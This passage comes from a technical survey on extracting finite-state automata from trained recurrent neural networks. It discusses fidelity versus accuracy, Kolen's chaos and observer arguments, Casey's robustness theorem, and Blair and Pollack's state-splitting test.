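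Sampling also causes problems for the algorithm. A cell with no recorded successors is compatible with every cell that has the same output, even if those cells are incompatible with one another, so the data may not determine which cells to merge. Jacobsson found that with too few strings, splitting and merging could undo each other in an endless loop. If the system is chaotic, so that tiny differences between hidden states keep growing, the algorithm keeps splitting cells until the data run out.

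Jacobsson and colleagues then applied CrySSMEx to a language network with 1,000 recurrent units and a vocabulary of 30 words. The early machines, with five and seven states, were readable. They showed the network's simple strategy of predicting "that", which was always grammatical, after almost any noun. But these machines still contained uncertain transitions. The algorithm had removed them all by round 38, but the resulting machine was very hard to read, and many of its states were based on little data.

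### How much the settings matter

In 2006 Jacobsson found no study that compared ways of forming cells, and only one, by Vahed and Omlin, that compared extraction methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later ran a larger experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), but they varied only the settings of a single method. They used k-means on second-order networks and, when transitions conflicted, kept the most frequent one. For each Tomita language they trained ten networks, each with a different random starting state, and extracted an automaton from each network with every k from 3 to 15, making 130 extractions per language.

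They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly. On average 75% succeeded, ranging from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1. Many of the failures came from small values of k. Language 3 needs an automaton with at least five states, so the lowest settings, which allowed only three or four, could not have worked. For most languages, accuracy was poor and variable below k = 8 and much better above it, which supports Zeng and colleagues' advice to choose a large k.

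Larger networks also gave the correct automaton over a wider range of k, probably because their clusters were better separated. For language 3, Wang and colleagues extracted a correct automaton after ten passes through the training data, while the network needed about 40 to classify every test string correctly. For language 5, they extracted one only after about 800 passes, when the network itself had stopped making errors.

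Wang and colleagues also presented the random starting states as an answer to Kolen's argument that small differences in the initial hidden state can grow and change the extracted machine. They found that a large enough k made the results insensitive to the starting state. But they trained a new network for each starting state, so each network could adapt to its own during training. Testing Kolen's argument, which concerns nearby states in one trained network, would require changing the starting state after training.

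## Measuring accuracy on the task and fidelity to the network

An automaton that corrects its network's mistakes is more accurate than the network but less faithful to it, so a high score on the task does not show that the automaton describes the network. In Omlin and Giles's comparison, the best automata made almost no errors on long strings, while the networks they were extracted from misclassified about one in twenty.

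### Four criteria

Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou gives formulas for the first two. Write A(x) for the automaton's answer on string x, N(x) for the network's answer and L(x) for the correct one. For strings x drawn from a test set,

accuracy = 1 − P( A(x) ≠ L(x) )

fidelity = 1 − P( A(x) ≠ N(x) )

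Accuracy and fidelity both depend on which strings are in the test set. Extracted rules are consistent if different training runs produce rules that classify the test strings the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by size, which for an automaton means the number of states and transitions.

An automaton's size matters even when fidelity is the only concern. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a standard state-merging algorithm can match a network perfectly on any finite sample. A machine with a separate state for every prefix of every sample string would also do so, by memorising the answers. High agreement is therefore more informative when the automaton is small.

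Consistency can conflict with fidelity. If two networks disagree on 5% of the test strings, perfectly faithful automata extracted from them must disagree on the same 5%. When networks with different errors all yield the same automaton, it may well be the right grammar, but it cannot describe every network exactly.

In 2006 Jacobsson found no study of automaton extraction that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most researchers had worked with successful networks, for which the two scores are nearly equal. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) later gave separate formulas for the two, and *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) reported fidelity from 82% to over 95% for extracted models whose accuracy was mostly within 10% of the network's.

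### Automata that outperform their networks

Omlin and Giles generated a random ten-state automaton and chose 1,000 strings, starting with the shortest and alternating between those it accepted and those it rejected. They trained 25 second-order networks with eight state units for each of five training sets, which contained the first 50, 100, 300, 700 or all 1,000 strings. From every network they extracted automata at each quantization level from 2 to 10 and discarded those that misclassified any training string. They then compared the smallest remaining automaton, which always came from the lowest remaining quantization level, with the others.

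The table gives average error rates on all strings of length 1 to 15 and on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000:

| Training strings | Networks, length 1–15 | Smallest automata, length 1–15 | Other automata, length 1–15 | Networks, length 1,000 | Smallest automata, length 1,000 | Other automata, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
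| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 0.52% | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 38.54% | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles concluded that the smallest automaton always outperformed the network. Their averages show one exception, where networks trained on 100 strings did better on short strings by a tenth of a percentage point.

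Omlin and Giles did not report fidelity, but the error rates put limits on it. When the only answers are accept and reject, two classifiers disagree on a string exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let e_N and e_A be the error rates of the network and the automaton, and let b be the share of strings that both get wrong. Then

disagreement = (e_N − b) + (e_A − b) = e_N + e_A − 2b

The disagreement is at least the difference between the two error rates, because b cannot exceed the smaller of them, and at most their sum, because b cannot be negative. If an automaton is more accurate than its network by some margin, it must disagree with the network on at least that share of the strings.

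For the networks trained on 1,000 strings, the smallest automata were almost always right, so the average disagreement on strings of length 1,000 can be narrowed to between 4.57% and 4.61%, a fidelity of about 95.4%. With 300 training strings, the disagreement could be anywhere from 13.50% to 38.28%.

Equal error rates do not guarantee high fidelity either. The other automata from the networks trained on 1,000 strings had an error rate of 4.41%, close to the networks' 4.59%. They could have disagreed with the networks on anywhere from 0.18% of the strings, if the networks also made all of the automata's mistakes, to 9%, if they had no mistakes in common.

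### Two explanations for the improvement

One explanation is that the network has learned the right grammar but applies it imprecisely. Small numerical errors build up as it reads a long string, and extraction removes them by returning to a fixed representative after every symbol. Omlin and Giles likewise attribute the networks' errors on long strings to their internal representation of the automaton becoming less stable with length.

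The other explanation is that the result owes more to the selection rule, which keeps the smallest automaton that fits the correct training labels. This rule might find the target grammar even if the network had not quite learned it. The network would then have helped the search, but we could learn little from the automaton's success about how the network works.

The results give some support to each explanation. With 1,000 training strings, even the automata that the rule rejected made fewer errors than the networks on short strings, 0.18% compared with 0.84%, so extraction itself seems to correct some errors. Finite automata cannot drift, but at length 1,000 these automata were barely better than the networks. Freedom from drift therefore cannot by itself explain why the smallest automata had an error rate of only 0.02%. The finer partitions may have turned some of the networks' errors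 into extra states, which choosing the smallest automaton avoided.

The selection rule was not enough by itself either. With 300 training strings, the automata it selected misclassified 12.39% of the long strings, and with 50 they were no better than the other automata. The rule selected from at most nine automata per network, so it could find the target only if the network's hidden states already came close to producing it.

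The networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.61% of strings of length 100, almost exactly the same share as at length 1,000. If drift were a steady build-up of error, the longer strings should have been much harder to classify. Perhaps the networks often recovered. In many automata, certain sequences of symbols lead to the same state from every starting point, so a network in the wrong state can return to the correct one after reading such a sequence.

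A useful control would be to give the same training strings to an algorithm that learns automata without a network. If it found the target automaton as often as extraction did, the accuracy of the extracted automata would be poor evidence about the networks. Omlin and Giles acknowledged that recurrent networks may not be the best tools for learning regular grammars, but they did not include such an algorithm in their comparison.

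Measuring fidelity by string length helps reconcile the two explanations. With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automata agreed with the networks on about 99.2% of strings up to length 15, but on only 95.4% of strings of length 1,000. The automata described the networks' behaviour on short strings well, but on long strings they showed what the networks would have done if they had kept following the same rules.

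### When accuracy and fidelity conflict

Zhou argued in 2004 that no extraction method can avoid the conflict between accuracy and fidelity. Suppose the analyst adds to the test set a string that the network misclassifies, and can revise the extracted rules to handle it. Copying the network's answer would lower the rules' accuracy, while giving the correct answer would lower their fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity would be only as accurate as the network.

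Because of this conflict, Zhou would judge rules by only one of the two scores, accuracy if the aim is good rules and fidelity if the aim is to explain the network. Consistency and comprehensibility remain criteria for both aims.

Some recent work clearly has the first aim. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) clusters hidden states to build transducers, which are automata that turn input strings into output strings, and contrasts this with earlier uses of clustering to interpret networks. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, extracts a discrete model and verifies that the model exactly matches a target algorithm. This verification covers the discrete model, and extending it to the network requires further assumptions about how stably the network runs.

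Accuracy is still useful when the aim is explanation. The difference between the network's accuracy and the automaton's is a lower bound on how often they disagree, which helps when a paper reports no fidelity score. Jacobsson also suggested marking the states of an extracted machine that are involved in the network's errors, to find where the network goes wrong. This requires both a faithful machine and the correct labels.

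Confusing accuracy on the task with fidelity to the network can distort comparisons between extraction methods. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared clustering with L*, an algorithm that builds an automaton by asking the network to classify strings. In one experiment, they stopped training each network once its validation accuracy passed 85%, and none exceeded 90%. For Tomita's fifth and sixth languages, whose minimal automata have four and three states, L* produced automata with more than 100 states, while clustering produced automata close to the correct size.

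A network that misclassifies at least a tenth of the strings does not compute the target language, and a faithful description of it might need many states. Dave and colleagues, however, treated the large machines as a sign that L* is unstable. The clustering method also benefited from the correct labels, because they extracted five machines from each network and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

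Their results on languages of balanced brackets are stronger evidence against L*. Gated networks often reached nearly 100% accuracy on these languages, but many of the automata that L* extracted from gated networks scored below 50%. An automaton with 50% accuracy must disagree with a nearly perfect network on about half the test strings, so both its accuracy and its fidelity are low.

### How to measure fidelity

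*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a fidelity of 100 for all seven Tomita languages. A perfect score shows only that the automaton and the network agree on the strings tested, so its strength as evidence depends on how the analyst chose those strings.

A single average over all strings up to some length mostly reflects the longest ones. Of the 65,534 strings of length 1 to 15 over two symbols, half have length 15. An automaton that disagreed with its network on every string of up to eight symbols but agreed on all longer ones would still have a fidelity of 99.2%. Reporting the score separately for each length would reveal the disagreement on short strings.

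The test should also include strings much longer than those used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a network on Tomita's fourth language, the strings without 000, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. After 70 passes through the training data, the network classified every test string in that range correctly, and so did the automaton they extracted from it. On strings of length 200, the automaton still classified every string correctly, but the network classified only 0.78% correctly. The automaton's fidelity to the network was therefore 100% on the short strings and less than 1% on the long ones.

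That test set also contained no strings in the language, because Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 strings in their natural proportions. About 32% of strings of length 15 are free of 000, but only about six in 100 million are at length 200. The network had accepted almost every string, whereas a machine that rejected every string would have scored 100%.

This imbalance also explains another of their results. They extracted incorrect automata, with accuracies of 93% and 98%, from two networks with nine hidden units that made no errors on short strings of languages 3 and 4. As the strings grew longer, the networks made more errors but the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues point out that rejected strings come to make up most of the longer test sets, and that the incorrect automata reject many of the same strings as the correct ones. The automata's rising accuracy therefore does not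 show that they handled long strings well in general.

The first Tomita language, which contains only strings of 1s, is an extreme case even at short lengths. It has one member of each length, so it accepts 11 of the 2,047 strings up to length 10. Suppose a network classifies all of them correctly, and the extracted machine simply rejects everything:

| Strings up to length 10 | Number | Machine agrees with the network on | Fidelity |
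|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the network | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejected by the network | 2,036 | 2,036 | 100% |
| All | 2,047 | 2,036 | 99.46% |

A useless machine gets an almost perfect overall score, but it averages only 50% when the strings that the network accepts and those it rejects are scored separately.

Random sampling makes this problem worse on longer strings. Only one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 belongs to the language, so a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The analyst has to add accepted strings deliberately, along with rejected strings that differ from them by one symbol. Watrous and Kuhn did this for one of their networks, which correctly classified a string of a hundred 1s and strings of 99 1s with a 0 added at the beginning or the end.

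The analyst must also decide which network outputs count as acceptance and which as rejection. Watrous and Kuhn counted an output above 0.9 as acceptance, one below 0.1 as rejection, and anything in between as undecided. By this standard, one network for the first language classified 78% of the strings correctly and left another 21% undecided. A single threshold at 0.5 would classify every undecided output as acceptance or rejection, and the fidelity of any automaton extracted from that network would depend partly on the choice of threshold.

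Even a well-chosen random sample can miss rare disagreements. If the network and automaton agree on 1,000 random strings, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The two-unit network in the worked example first disagrees with its automaton on 000 followed by thirteen 1s, and a random sample of 1,000 strings of length 16 would miss that string more than 98% of the time. A direct search for disagreements can find strings that random sampling misses. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) made such a search part of the extraction.

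## When the partition, not the network, produces the automaton

Smaller cells remove some disagreements between an automaton and its network. Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), argued that in some networks no cell is small enough, because hidden states that start almost identical can later behave differently. He also argued that how an observer divides the state space can determine what kind of machine a system appears to be. Casey, in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996), proved that if a network performs a finite-state computation reliably despite small errors, its state space must contain separate regions that match the states of the minimal automaton. A fine enough partition will recover these regions, which limits Kolen's first argument. The analyst still has to show that a particular trained network is reliable in this sense.

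### Hidden states that start together and separate

Kolen starts from the definition that two states are equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. Grids and clustering instead group hidden states by distance.

Kolen's example is a network with three hidden units that reads no input. At each step it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed weight matrix and applies tanh, a sigmoid that ranges from −1 to 1. The output is A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. All of them gave A at the start and B one step later, but at step seven some gave A and others B. By about step 50 the states had spread over the whole attractor, the region where the network stays in the long run. The greatest distance between any two had grown exponentially until it reached the size of that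 region.

This kind of separation is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is a defining feature of chaos. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995), Tiňo, Horne and colleagues cite work showing that a network with only two hidden units can behave this way.

The logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), is simple enough to follow on a calculator. Suppose the output is A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above:

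| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | A, A |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | B, B |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | B, B |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | B, B |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | A, A |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | A, A |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | A, A |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | B, B |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | A, B |

A small gap between two starting points roughly doubles per step on average, so starting ten times closer delays the disagreement in their outputs by only about three steps. Any two different starting points eventually give different outputs, so no two are equivalent. Every number between 0 and 1 is therefore a separate state, and every cell, however narrow, contains states that are not equivalent.

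The equal-interval search would still return a deterministic automaton. Without input, a finite automaton must eventually repeat the same cycle of outputs, but the sequence from 0.300 never does. After one step x is 21/25, and every further step squares the denominator, so no value recurs.

An analyst who recorded transitions from many starting points would see conflicting transitions instead. Kolen thought it very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell whether these come from a nondeterministic system with few states or a deterministic one with many. For the logistic map, a one-state machine that emits A or B with equal probability reproduces the frequencies of all output sequences, but it cannot predict the next output better than chance.

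The argument applies fully only to strings of unlimited length. Kolen accepted clustering for feedforward networks because each layer keeps neighbouring points together. A single step of a recurrent network does the same, and so does any fixed number of steps if the points start close enough. For the logistic map, keeping points together for one more step requires cells about half as wide. An automaton can therefore match a chaotic network on strings up to some length, but the number of states it needs may grow exponentially with that length.

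This argument applies only to networks that push some hidden states apart, because cells don't keep splitting in other networks, whereas Kolen's point applies to untrained networks, where contraction produces the clusters.

Hidden states can also be close but inequivalent without any chaos. In the two-unit network for strings without 000, the hidden states after 0001 and 00011 are about 0.02 apart. After eleven more 1s, the network rejects the first string and accepts the second. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an extraction method that merges hidden states once they have become the same activation vector, because every later symbol will affect them identically. This reasoning is exact for identical vectors, but analysts usually have vectors that are only very close, for which it is a working assumption.

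*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes a test for chaos in a trained LSTM, a widely used gated recurrent network. The analyst isolates the recurrent part, adds a small disturbance to the hidden state, and measures how far apart the disturbed and undisturbed states are many steps later. In the results it describes, the network began training in the ordered phase, where disturbances shrink, and later became chaotic. Its validation loss was lowest near the transition. Trained networks can therefore be chaotic in practice, although testing the isolated recurrent part does not show how the network responds to disturbances while it reads ordinary input.

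### The observers' paradox

Kolen's second argument comes from his work with Jordan Pollack. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993), they asked whether the class of a language tells us anything about the system that produced it. Their example needs two classes beyond the regular languages. A language is context-free if an automaton with a stack can recognise it. A stack is an unlimited memory in which the automaton can add or remove symbols only at the top. To check that a string has n r's followed by n l's, written rⁿlⁿ, the automaton adds a symbol for each r and removes one for each l. This fails for rⁿcⁿlⁿ, because matching the c's to the r's empties the stack before the l's begin. That language is context-sensitive, which means recognising it takes a working memory that can grow in proportion to the string's length.

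Suppose an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and at regular intervals writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. If a full turn takes 6.8 intervals, the dot spends 3.4 in each half, so every run has three or four letters. If a run of r's and the run of l's after it count as one sentence, this wheel produces only the sentences rrrlll, rrrllll and rrrrlll.

Kolen and Pollack then pooled the sentences from wheels turning at different speeds, much as a linguist infers a language from many speakers. Slower wheels give longer runs, with no upper limit, but the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence never differ by more than one, so the pooled language is context-free and not regular. It becomes context-sensitive if the observer divides the same circle into three regions, r, c and l, or keeps the two regions but takes three runs per sentence instead of two.

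Kolen and Pollack concluded that computational complexity, unlike mass, is not an intrinsic property of a physical system. Hilary Putnam had argued that one can interpret any open physical system as any finite automaton after the fact, and John Searle had argued that the wall behind him must be running the word processor Wordstar under some description. Kolen and Pollack extended this argument from the number of states to the class of language.

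Kolen and Pollack's more careful conclusion is that complexity arises from the interaction of the system's dynamics with the measurement. Their example supports this version, but not the claim that complexity belongs to the observation alone. The nearly equal runs depend on both the dot's steady rotation and the observer's choice of equal regions. A dot at rest would give the same letter forever, however the observer divided the circle.

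The context-free label also depends on pooling. A single wheel at a fixed speed has at most three sentences, and every finite language is regular. To meet this objection, Kolen and Pollack built a single system in which a logistic map slowly changes the speed. When they plotted the length of each run of r's against the length of the next run of l's, the points lay along a diagonal for runs of up to several hundred letters. The plot suggests a context-free language but cannot establish one, since a large enough finite automaton can accept any finite set of sentences.

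Nothing in the wheel works like a stack. Kolen and Pollack rejected the idea that its speed and angle together act as a stack, because a stack must be able to add and remove arbitrary symbols. The example is most convincing as a warning not to infer a mechanism from the class of a language.

### From the wheel to a trained network

The wheel has no inputs, and no outputs until an observer defines them. By contrast, a network trained to recognise a language reads symbols that the task defines, and its designer chooses the response unit and acceptance threshold before anyone examines the hidden states. Together with the weights and starting state, these choices determine which strings the network accepts. That set has one minimal finite automaton if it is regular and none if it is not, however the analyst partitions the hidden states.

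For the two-unit network, the search returns different automata at q = 2 and q = 3, but the network's outputs stay the same. The partition alone can produce a wrong automaton, but comparing it with the network can reveal the error.

Kolen wrote that the researcher's bias determines whether a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton. For a recogniser with a fixed output rule, this is true only of the choices that remain open. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the two-unit network would accept a string with 000 after twelve further 1s instead of thirteen, and with a threshold of 0.9 it would need fourteen. An analyst who cared only about strings of up to 15 symbols could call the network equivalent to the four-state automaton. Observers have much more freedom when they interpret hidden states without a fixed output rule, as researchers do with probes.

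### Casey's theorem

Casey showed that an RNN performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton. According to Tiňo and colleagues, this result requires the network to classify every string correctly, however long, even if rounding or other errors shift the hidden state by any amount up to ε after each symbol. It also requires the accepting and rejecting regions to include their own boundaries, which leaves a gap between them.

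Under these conditions, the hidden states that stand for different states of the minimal automaton must form disjoint regions. Suppose that errors could bring the network to the same hidden state after two strings that lead to different automaton states. Some continuation makes one string acceptable and the other not. If no further errors occurred, the network would classify both extended strings the same way, so it would be wrong about one of them. Each region also has some width, because it includes everything within ε of the hidden states that the network reaches without error.

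*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, another section of Forcada's account, turns this picture into a definition of when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. Each automaton state qⱼ has a region Xⱼ, and the regions do not overlap. If symbol k leads from qⱼ to qᵢ, then

fₖ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ

where fₖ is the network's update for that symbol. Every hidden state in the first region must move into the second, not only a representative. The network must also start in the right region, and its output must be correct throughout each region. Some parts of the state space may belong to no region.

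Casey's conditions also explain why the equal-interval search succeeds when the cells are small enough. After each symbol, the extracted automaton in effect replaces the network's hidden state with the representative of its cell. This moves the state by at most the cell's diagonal, √N/q. If that is less than ε, the network can tolerate the error, so the automaton classifies every string correctly. With two hidden units and ε = 0.01, any q of 142 or more is guaranteed to work, although a much smaller value may be enough.

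Without the allowance for errors, a network could match an automaton exactly and still have regions with no width. Each possible continuation restricts which hidden states can represent a given automaton state. A suitable hidden state has some room around it when there are finitely many restrictions, but may have none when there are infinitely many. Tiňo and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small disturbance could then make the network fail.

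The theorem also implies that each loop in the automaton requires an attractor in the network. The rejecting state q4 has a loop on 1, so there must be a set of rejecting hidden states that nearby states move towards as the network reads 1s. The two-unit network has no such set. Once h₂ is close to 1, each further 1 changes h₁ to about g(24h₁ − 4), which is larger than h₁ throughout the rejecting range. The response unit, h₁, therefore rises gradually until the network accepts.

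Changing the constant in the update of h₁ for the symbol 1 from −20 to −20.5 corrects this. The new value is then about g(24h₁ − 4.5), which has fixed points at 0.016 and 0.092. The lower one is attracting, so h₁ settles at 0.016 and stays there however many 1s follow. The corrected network classifies every string correctly. Even if an error raised h₁ by 0.01 after every symbol, h₁ would stay below 0.05 once the string contained 000. Tiňo and colleagues found that fixed points in two-unit networks most typically appear this way, as a pair, when a weight passes a critical value.

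At q = 3, the search returns the same six-state machine for both versions of the network, but the machine correctly describes only one of them. If a network is robust, a fine enough partition will recover its automaton, but recovering a plausible automaton does not show that the network is robust.

### The 1998 correction

Casey's 1996 paper also states, as a corollary, that a network with finitely many units and noise in its hidden state can perform only finite-state computations if it must always give the right answer. This is a stronger claim than the main theorem, which assumes that the language is regular and describes how the network must represent it.

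Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in Casey's proof. Casey had argued that a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors. But that interval contains infinitely many such sets, namely the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Maass and Orponen also objected that the corollary relied on a proof that already assumed the language was regular.

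In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) accepted that the proof was incorrect. He explained that he had relied on the contents of the theorem's proof, which were more general than the theorem's statement. He restated the theorem in the necessary generality and gave a corrected proof of the corollary.

The corollary holds because errors of up to a fixed ε give every region at least a minimum volume, and only finitely many such regions fit in the state space. The counterexample requires intervals that become arbitrarily narrow, which this minimum rules out. With a single hidden unit and ε = 0.01, each region is at least 0.01 wide, so at most 100 fit. The correction did not withdraw the claim that matters most for extraction, that a robust network has separate regions for the states of the minimal automaton.

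### Networks with random noise

Casey required the network never to make a mistake, which is impossible under many realistic kinds of noise. Gaussian noise, for example, can move a hidden state anywhere in the state space with some small probability, so any hidden state can occur after any string. Maass and Orponen required only that the network give the right answer with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. They proved that if the noise's probability density meets a mild continuity condition, such a network can recognise only regular languages. This holds however small the noise is, and even with unlimited computing time and arbitrarily precise weights. Without noise, some recurrent networks can recognise languages that are not even context-free.

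Conversely, they stated that for every regular language there is a noise level below which a suitable recurrent network recognises it without errors.

These results limit the observers' paradox because they bound what a noisy recogniser can compute, however its state space is divided. They give less support to extraction, because under Gaussian noise the hidden states for different automaton states overlap, and an analyst cannot expect to find the disjoint regions of Casey's theorem. Maass and Orponen had to treat probability distributions over hidden states as the states of the system.

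A regular language does not guarantee a readable automaton either. A network whose N hidden activations are 32-bit numbers has at most 2³²ᴺ hidden states, so it is already a finite automaton. For two units, the limit is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. An analyst therefore wants to know whether a small automaton describes the network.

### Building automaton states that do not drift

Trained networks often lose track of their automaton states on long strings, but sigmoid units do not make this inevitable. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to set the weights of a second-order network so that its automaton states remain stable on strings of any length. The network has one hidden unit for each automaton state and one response unit. A single number H sets the strength of all the weights:

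| Parameter, for each state and symbol | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight from the state's unit to the next state's unit | +H |
| Weight from the state's unit to itself | +H if the symbol leads back to the same state, otherwise −H |
| Weight from the state's unit to the response unit | +H if the next state accepts, −H if it rejects |
| Bias of every unit | −H/2 |

For the language without 000, this takes five units and at most 24 weights. Suppose the network is in q1, so the unit for q1 is close to 1 and the other state units are close to 0. When the network reads a 0, the unit for q2 receives about H − H/2 = H/2 and switches on, while the unit for q1 receives about −H − H/2 and switches off. With H = 8, an input of H/2 gives an activation of 0.98.

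The activations are never exactly 0 or 1, and small deviations could build up over a long string. The sigmoid prevents this if H is large enough. In the simplest case, where a unit receives only one signal x, its next activation is g(H(x − 1/2)). When H is greater than 4, this function has an attracting fixed point near 0, another near 1, and a repelling one at 0.5. For H = 8, the attracting points are 0.02 and 0.98, and low and high activations move back toward them at every step. When H is 4 or less, the only fixed point is 0.5, and the difference between high and low disappears.

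Weak signals from other units disturb this process, so H may have to be larger when many automaton states lead to the same next state. Omlin and Giles derived sufficient conditions on H, but these conditions are stricter than most automata need. They encoded a random 100-state automaton in a network with 101 state units and tested it on 1,000 strings of length 1,000. The network made no errors when H was above 6.3.

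The construction shows that continuous hidden states can maintain finite-state behaviour, but like Minsky's, it concerns a network designed by hand. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) describes small networks with a similar property, in which the state space splits into separate regions and the dynamics map each region into its own interior. According to the paper, ordinary recurrent networks fail to reach such solutions because of the usual training objectives, not because of continuous activation functions such as tanh.

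### Showing that a trained network is robust

Evidence that trained networks can meet Casey's conditions comes mostly from small tasks. Tiňo and colleagues trained networks with two or three state units on simple automata. They covered the state space with a fine grid of points and grouped the points by the network's outputs on a set of test strings rather than by distance. This comes close to the equivalence that Kolen said extraction should respect, although they could test only finitely many strings. The resulting regions were generally connected and had simple shapes. Whenever the automaton had a loop, they found an attracting fixed point, and a cycle of five states produced an attracting orbit of period five.

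Training can also make networks more robust. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks trained with noise inside their activation functions, which pushes the units towards their extreme values. The hidden states formed discrete clusters, and the networks recovered from small random disturbances. They also classified strings several orders of magnitude longer than those in training, with no apparent loss of accuracy.

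Other trained networks clearly did not meet the conditions of Casey's theorem. In nearly all of Zeng and colleagues' networks, the clusters drifted together on long strings. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, found several networks that appeared not to compute a regular language. For such networks, the theorem does not guarantee that a partition yielding an exact automaton exists.

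High accuracy on a sample of strings does not establish robustness either. The two versions of the two-unit network agree on every string up to length 15, but only one has the attractor that the automaton requires. An analyst can prove robustness in a network this small by finding regions that satisfy Forcada's condition with some margin for error. In larger networks, researchers usually have to disturb the hidden state and test much longer strings, which can reveal instability but cannot rule it out.

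Kolen conceded that the network's dynamics may not matter if the aim is only to obtain an automaton, because the engineer discards the network after extraction. He compared training to interior-point methods in linear programming, which reach a solution at a corner of the feasible region by moving through its interior instead of along its edges. Training similarly moves through continuous networks to reach a discrete machine. He still questioned whether a recurrent network was the best choice when the language was known to be regular, since tractable algorithms for learning automata already existed.

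## Testing whether a trained network has become a finite-state machine

Casey proved that a fine enough partition recovers the automaton of any network that performs a finite-state computation robustly, but an analyst who has just trained a network does not know whether it meets that condition. Blair and Pollack devised a test that does not assume it does. The test groups hidden states by what the network does next rather than by where they lie. If the procedure stops, the resulting automaton agrees with the network on every string. Blair and Pollack ran an approximate version on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages. After 10,000 passes through the training data, three of the networks still did not appear to be finite-state machines.

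### Splitting cells by behaviour

The procedure considers only reachable hidden states, meaning those that the network can enter from its starting state by reading some string.

1. Put the reachable states that the network accepts in one cell and those it rejects in another.
2. Draw an arrow labelled with a symbol from one cell to another if that symbol takes any hidden state in the first cell into the second.
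3. If no cell has two arrows with the same symbol, the machine is deterministic. Stop.
4. Otherwise, split the cells so that two hidden states stay together only if every symbol takes them to the same cell. Return to step 2.

This is the minimisation procedure for automata, applied to hidden states. On the corrected two-unit network for strings without 000, the first round separates the states reached after 00 from the other accepted states, and the second separates those reached after a single 0 from the rest. The machine then has four cells and is deterministic.

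The original version, in which the response unit slowly rises during a run of 1s, gives a different result:

| Rounds of splitting | Cells, corrected network | Cells, original network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 (stops) | 6 |
| 3 | – | 7 |
| 12 | – | 16 (stops) |

After 000, the original network accepts again once it has read thirteen 1s in a row. It therefore needs, besides the three accepting states, 13 rejecting states to count the 1s since the last 0. The equal-interval search found the same four-state machine for both versions, but the splitting procedure distinguished them.

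The final automaton matches the network exactly because its current state is always the cell that contains the network's hidden state. This is true at the start. If it is true before a symbol is read, it is also true afterwards, because the network's move follows one of the arrows for that symbol, and a deterministic machine has only one such arrow from each state. Each cell lies entirely on one side of the accept/reject boundary, so the automaton and the network give the same answer for strings of any length. Further rounds would change nothing, because each symbol takes all the hidden states in a cell to the same next cell.

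After k rounds of splitting, two hidden states share a cell exactly when the network gives the same answers after every continuation of up to k symbols. In the original two-unit network, the eleventh round therefore separates the nearly identical hidden states after 0001 and 00011. Clustering offers no such guarantee because it groups hidden states by distance. CrySSMEx does split cells by behaviour, but it uses only recorded hidden states, so a deterministic result guarantees nothing about strings outside the sample.

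### Comparing two resolutions

A computer cannot carry out the procedure exactly on a continuous state space, so Blair and Pollack covered the space with a regular grid of points and rounded every new hidden state to the nearest one. The rounded network has finitely many states, so the splitting always stops, even if the real network is not a finite-state machine. They therefore ran the procedure on a grid of 200 by 200 points and again on one of 500 by 500. If the network is a finite-state machine, the number of extracted states should level off as the grid gets finer. Otherwise, it should keep growing.

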